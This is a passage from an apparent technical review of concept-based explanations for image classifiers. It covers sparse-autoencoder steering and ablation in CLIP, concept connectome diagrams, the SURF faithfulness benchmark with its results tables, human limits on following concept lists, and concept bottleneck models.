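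The researchers also compared features with neurons. A quarter of the features (some 12,000) could together steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the neurons (192 of the layer's 768) towards about 50. The neurons therefore reached more words per unit (0.26 against 0.05), although the researchers present the result as a clear advantage for features. They also report that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable. An SAE is useful because it provides many more units for steering the model, but a typical feature doesn't steer it better than a typical neuron.

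Steering also shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary photographs. Setting a feature's score to 150 in every patch probably takes the activations well outside their normal range, and Joseph and colleagues suggest this as one reason why many features have diffuse effects. This problem is another form of Kumar and Ahuja's second objection. If pushing hard enough in any direction near the end of the network makes some word score highest, then we learn little about how CLIP recognises dragons even from a "perfectly" steerable feature.

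Their ablation tests are more informative because the removed features are active on real images. They looked for features that were more active on faces with blond hair than on other faces, set them to zero, and measured how well CLIP classified the faces by gender. If CLIP used hair colour as a clue to gender, removing these features should improve accuracy most for the group whose hair colour is misleading. They repeated the test with backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. For comparison, they also removed neurons chosen in the same way.

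| Task and layer with the largest gain | Accuracy on the worst group before | After removing neurons | After removing SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, ignoring blond hair (layer 7) | 77.8% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Type of bird, ignoring the background (layer 2) | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

The features did better than the neurons, but the gains are small. All the accuracies for the worst group of faces are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably contained 180 images, which makes the gain about six images. These results also come from the best of 12 layers. In seven of the layers, removing background features made no difference to accuracy on the worst group of birds. When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best results rose to 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds, so CLIP was still wrong about most of the birds in that group. Either the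 SAE features don't capture the background well or enough of it remains in other features, so a weak result here doesn't show that CLIP ignores the background.

The strongest result comes from pictures with misleading text. CLIP often misclassifies a picture if someone writes the name of another class on it. Joseph and colleagues found 495 features, 1% of the dictionary, that were associated with added text. Removing them raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The 25-point gain on the third set, with so little damage elsewhere, is good evidence that CLIP uses these features when text misleads it. Because the features were removed together, the result doesn't show what any one of them does.

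The same caution applies to *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses SAE features to steer CLIP without labels. In one experiment, applying SAEs with 128 active features to the last layer of a larger CLIP model improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than on a smaller model. This shows that SAE features can be useful for changing a model's behaviour, but an improvement in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the model relies on a particular concept.

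### Following concepts from layer to layer

The interventions so far measure a concept's effect on the final output. A concept in an early layer can affect the output only through later layers, so one can also look for the later concepts it contributes to. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps these contributions for a whole network. It produces a diagram of concepts arranged by layer, with lines showing how strongly an earlier concept contributes to a later one.

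They build it in three steps:

1. Divide the images of a class into regions with similar activations, starting at the last layer. Each region then splits into smaller regions in the layer below, so the pieces of an early layer lie inside those of a later one.
2. Black out everything outside each region, run the regions through the network again and group them with k-means, separately for each layer. The cluster centres are the concepts.
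3. Measure the connections with ITCAV, a version of TCAV that replaces the class score with a concept from a later layer.

CRAFT's regions come from the network's activations, unlike ACE's segments. CRAFT also looks for sub-concepts in earlier layers, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to the original concept.

For the tow truck class in VGG16, the first layers combine oriented patterns with the colour brown to form a concept for green and brown oriented patterns. In the middle of the network, concepts for wheels and asphalt contribute to a concept for "wheel on the road". The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for things around them, such as roads, trees, people and the car on the hook. Both strongly influence the class score. Kowal and colleagues also use the diagrams to look for the layer where a misclassification begins.

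The connections depend on derivatives and concept vectors, so they have TCAV's weaknesses. Wheels and asphalt usually appear together, and a vector for asphalt learned from such pictures may partly represent wheels. The connection from asphalt to "wheel on the road" would then partly reflect wheels, just as the vector for red partly represented cubes.

A derivative can also miss a necessary concept. Suppose the score for "wheel on the road" is the smaller of the wheel score and the asphalt score, and a patch has a wheel score of 1 and an asphalt score of 2. A small change in the asphalt score doesn't affect the "wheel on the road" score, so the derivative is zero, but removing the asphalt lowers the score from 1 to 0. To test a line in the diagram, one would have to remove the earlier concept and measure how much the later one drops, then repeat this with another concept from the earlier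 concept's layer as a control.

Later work has applied the same idea to transformers and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,600 SAE features across all layers. They found a progression from simple patterns to meaningful objects, and specialised features for curves and positions. They then replaced the transformer's computations with these features. This is a more demanding test than drawing a diagram, because the replacement should behave differently from the original if important features or connections are missing.

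## Testing whether the explanation reproduces the output: SURF

If a list of concepts and their importances explains a network's answer, it should be possible to calculate the answer from the list and the concept scores. Kumar and Ahuja turned this idea into a test called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness). The test leaves the photograph and the network unchanged, so it avoids the problems of deleting concepts.

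### A weighted sum of concept scores

SURF multiplies each concept score by the concept's importance and adds up the results to estimate the logit for class *k*:

estimated logit_k = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + b_k

Here u₁ is the photograph's score for the first concept of class *k*, α₁ is that concept's importance for the class, and b_k is the network's own constant. A function that predicts the output from the explanation alone is called a surrogate. This one needs no training, unlike the conversion network in ConceptSHAP's completeness score. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be simple because it represents the calculation a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the output. They also want it to use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and to predict the output for every class.

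For example, a toy network gives a zebra photograph logits of 4 for zebra, 2 for horse and 0 for cab. An explanation has two concepts for each class, and its constants are 0. The yellow-paint concept responds weakly to the dry grass in the photograph.

| Class | Score × importance | Estimated logit | Network's logit | Estimated probability | Network's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
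| Zebra | stripes 1.2 × 2, mane 0.6 × 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Horse | hooves 0.5 × 2, long face 1 × 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Cab | yellow paint 0.5 × 2, windows 0 × 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

SURF measures two errors and averages each over many photographs:

- The logit error is the average difference between the estimated and actual logits over all classes. Here it is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.
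- The probability error is half the sum of the differences between the estimated and actual probabilities. Here it is (0.202 + 0.128 + 0.074)/2 ≈ 0.20, so the surrogate puts 20% of the probability on the wrong classes. The error is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 1.

The surrogate and the network both choose zebra, so a test that compared only their top classes would find no error at all.

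Kumar and Ahuja measure the error in both logits and probabilities because each measure has a weakness. Logits have no fixed scale, so it is hard to say whether an error of 0.67 is large. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the top class dominates them. If the network's logits were 10, 0 and 0 and the estimates were 10, 5 and −5, the probability error would be less than 0.01, even though two of the three logits would be off by 5.

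### A check with random importances

Nobody knows what faithfulness score a real explanation should get, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness is known in advance. The explanations are for a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object.

The first explanation is perfect because it copies the network's last layer. Each class has one concept, which is the direction of the class's weight vector, and the concept's importance is the length of that vector. The second keeps these concepts but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third also replaces the concepts with random directions.

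The table compares SURF with the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for ICE, which rebuilds the activation from the concept scores and passes it through the network's last layer. For each surrogate, the table shows how often it chose the same class as the network, and its probability error.

| Explanation | SURF: same class | SURF: error | ICE's measure: same class | ICE's measure: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
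| Perfect | 100% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances and concepts | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.3% | 0.882 |

ICE's measure still gives a perfect faithfulness score when the importances are random, because it doesn't use them. SURF's probability error rises sharply, even though its surrogate's top class still matches the network's for 97.5% of the photographs. That class's logit is presumably so high that it usually remains the largest even after multiplication by a small random number. Agreement on the top class is therefore a poor test of whether the importances are right.

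A version of ConceptSHAP's measure did worse. Its trained surrogate matched the network's class for only 9.0% of photographs with perfect concepts, but for 97.6% with random ones. With the random concepts, the learned conversion made up for their lack of meaning. The low match with perfect concepts looks like a failure of training, since a suitable conversion almost certainly exists. These results are a good reason to distrust such surrogates, but they don't show how the original ConceptSHAP would have done. The original converts the scores for all classes together, while this version's surrogate receives the score for one class at a time.

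SURF passes the check mostly because its surrogate has the same form as the layer that the perfect explanation copies. In the table, perfect concepts with bad importances have a probability error of 0.862, close to the 0.883 for random concepts. A high error therefore doesn't show whether the concepts or the importances are at fault.

### Seven methods on one network

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts for each class. The SAE learned one shared dictionary of 505 concepts, five for each of the 101 classes, and could use five at a time. The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of the classes matches the network's, and 1 means the rankings are the same.

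| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation | Same class as the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

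The paper concludes that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Even the SAE's surrogate puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The last four methods have logit errors slightly above 3.17, the error for random concepts and importances in the earlier check.

The order changed somewhat when Kumar and Ahuja repeated the test on VGG11 and InceptionV3, though the SAE again had the lowest errors. On VGG11, its probability error was 0.567, only a little better than ICE's 0.616, and its surrogate chose the network's class for just 62.4% of photographs, compared with 93.7% for ICE. Its logit error there was only 0.47, less than half its logit error on the ResNet-50, so a surrogate can have a small logit error and still often choose a different class from the network.

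Two further tests used faces. In one, a network judged which attributes a face had, and the surrogates had to reproduce its yes-or-no answers. MCD matched 96.6% of them, the SAE 81.9% and ICE 76.1%. ConceptSHAP and CDISCO were close to 50%, and CRAFT matched only 19.6%. In the other test, a vision transformer estimated people's ages. The SAE's surrogate, with five concepts, differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The other methods either couldn't handle this network or couldn't handle a task without classes. "Unfaithful" seems a harsh description of the SAE's result, because its error, though not negligible, was smaller than the 5.14 years by which the network's own estimates missed the true ages.

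### Importances that were not designed as weights

SURF uses every method's importances as weights in a sum, although several of them were not designed for that. According to the paper's appendix, the importances were TCAV scores for ICE, Sobol indices for CRAFT and Shapley values for ConceptSHAP. The appendix mentions no rescaling.

Wrongly scaled importances alone can produce a large error. Suppose an explanation of the zebra photograph has the right concepts, with importances in the right proportions, but every importance is ten times too small. The estimated logits are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The probability error is 0.47, and multiplying every importance by ten would remove it.

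CRAFT's results fit this pattern. Its surrogate chose the network's class for 90.6% of the photographs, so its concepts and importances contain a lot of information about the prediction. But its probability error was nearly the same as for random concepts, as one would expect if the highest logits were in a sensible order but far too close together. Kumar and Ahuja don't report testing this, which one could do by multiplying all of CRAFT's importances by a constant chosen on the training photographs.

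A constant wouldn't correct the signs, however. A Sobol index measures how much the output varies with a concept, not whether the concept raises or lowers it. NMF scores are never negative either, so a concept that counts against an attribute still increases the sum. This may be one reason CRAFT did much worse than guessing on the face attributes. TCAV scores are poor weights too, because a TCAV score for a logit at the last layer is always 0 or 1.

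MCD and HU-MCD had an advantage here, because Kumar and Ahuja chose importances for them that do work as weights. For each direction *v* in a concept's subspace, the importance is the dot product of *v* with the class weights *w*. With two directions, the surrogate then computes

u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) · w

The right-hand side rebuilds the activation from the concepts and applies the class weights, which is the calculation behind ICE's measure. For MCD and HU-MCD, the error therefore comes entirely from leaving out the residual. ICE and CRAFT could have been given the same kind of importances, since v · w is also each concept's weight in ICE's formula for the logit. The appendix doesn't explain how the SAE's importances were set. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the importances rather than the concepts, and the table can't show how much.

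SURF also uses more than five numbers per class for MCD and HU-MCD, because each of their concepts can have many directions and every direction gets its own weight.

Another difficulty affects all the methods that build a separate dictionary for each class. To estimate every logit for a zebra photograph, SURF has to score the photograph on the concepts for cabs, which came only from photographs that the network had classified as cabs. Kumar and Ahuja give this mismatch as one of the main reasons for the high errors, and it helps explain why the SAE, with its shared dictionary, does best. It is reasonable to require a complete explanation of the answer to cover every logit, because the probability of zebra depends on all of them, and an explanation of the zebra logit alone can't show why the network preferred zebra to horse. But this requirement is stricter than what these methods were built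 to meet, since CRAFT's concepts for cabs were never meant to explain why a zebra isn't a cab.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that multiplying these concept scores by the published kinds of importance doesn't reproduce the network's output. Explanations that show a bar next to each concept encourage readers to do roughly this multiplication. The benchmark is weaker evidence that the concepts themselves are wrong. For MCD and HU-MCD, the importances don't cause the errors, which are 0.426 and 0.384 and show that five concepts per class leave out a lot.

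SURF also covers only the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum of activations. Earlier layers do most of the processing needed to recognise a zebra, and even a perfect score would leave that processing unexplained. The output depends on those layers' activations in a more complicated way, and Kumar and Ahuja leave them to future research. If anything, the restriction makes the poor scores more worrying, because the last layer should be the easiest to explain.

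### More concepts, and how many people can follow

Adding concepts often failed to reduce the error on the ResNet-50, though it should have. Kumar and Ahuja found that CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both had few concepts, but MCD overtook it as the number grew. This qualifies the lead that Grobrügge and colleagues reported for HU-MCD in their deletion tests.

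Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at the point where the curve levels off, instead of fixing it arbitrarily at 10 or 25. This is sensible when the curve does level off, but it doesn't take into account how many concepts a reader can understand.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. Its explanations of a scene-recognition network were weighted sums of concepts, the same form as SURF's surrogate. People had supplied the concepts' names, such as "bed". The 125 participants, recruited online, saw 10 photographs each. They ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph, and the computer used their answers to calculate scores for four classes. One group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

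| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Network's class predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them. They also spent less time on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with eight, so haste may explain some of the additional misses.

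The last column is more troubling. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the right concepts makes the explanation give the network's class, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. People got more than a third of the predictions wrong because they made mistakes in recognising concepts. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the network and still fail when a person uses it. This explanation also did hardly better than ten example images, which took less time.

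When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and saw how many predictions each option explained correctly, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. The exact limit is uncertain, since predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and most participants knew little about machine learning. An engineer looking for a fault might well accept a longer list. Discovered concepts may also be harder to recognise than the ones in this study, because they come as groups of image patches instead of words.

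Five concepts per class is well within this limit for a reader who cares about only one class. But reproducing all the probabilities for Caltech-101 takes 505 concepts, far more than anyone in the study had to deal with.

### Models that predict only through discovered concepts

Another way to make an explanation match the output is to build a concept bottleneck model, a new classifier whose only input is the concept scores. Older versions needed a list of concepts from people or a language model, but newer ones take their concepts from a trained network.

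*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept bottleneck model called UCBM. It uses CRAFT to find concepts in an existing network, and measures each concept's presence in an image by the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the image's activation. UCBM keeps only the highest similarities for each image, and a newly trained linear classifier turns them into class scores.

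| Images | Original network | UCBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 53.7% | 51.2% |

The loss of accuracy is small. On ImageNet, UCBM has 3,000 concepts and uses an average of 42 per image. An earlier model used more than 4,000, so this is a large improvement, but it is still above the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

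Keeping only a few scores also helps show whether the discovered concepts are better than random ones. A linear classifier can do well even with random concepts if it has enough of them, because their scores together still carry much of the information in the activation. Schrodi and colleagues found that as they reduced the number of active concepts, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but stayed high with discovered ones, which is better evidence for the discovered concepts than accuracy alone.

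*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses an SAE to find concepts in CLIP. Language models describe the top images for each concept, propose short phrases such as "yellow petals with red veining", and discard the unsuitable ones. PCBM-ReD, the paper's method, then rebuilds each image embedding from the text embeddings of a few phrases, discards the rest of the embedding, and trains a linear classifier on the result. It averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full embeddings. On three of the datasets, accuracy almost stopped improving at 300 concepts. Accuracy fell when the concepts came from a different image encoder, which suggests that the discovery step finds something specific to the network.

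In both models, the class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so the concepts' contributions add up to it exactly. This helps with correcting errors. UCBM misclassified a loggerhead turtle as a volcano, and Schrodi and colleagues fixed this by raising one weight between a concept and the turtle class, without changing overall test accuracy. The weighted sum doesn't explain how the network computes the concept scores from the pixels, and a concept may still respond to something other than what its name or examples suggest.

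But the exact sum explains the new model rather than the original. The new model's classifier learned from the correct labels, not from the original network's answers, so each model can be right where the other is wrong. Someone who is free to replace the original network may find the small loss of accuracy well worth it, but anyone who has to find out why a network already in use made a particular mistake can't assume that the replacement made it for the same reason.

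To filter concepts for PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues tell a language model to give low scores to shortcuts, such as concepts that describe the background. This is reasonable when designing a better classifier. But for the plant disease network that Amara and colleagues examined, the filter could remove the concept that an analyst most needs to see, which is the light purple background of the apple scab photographs.
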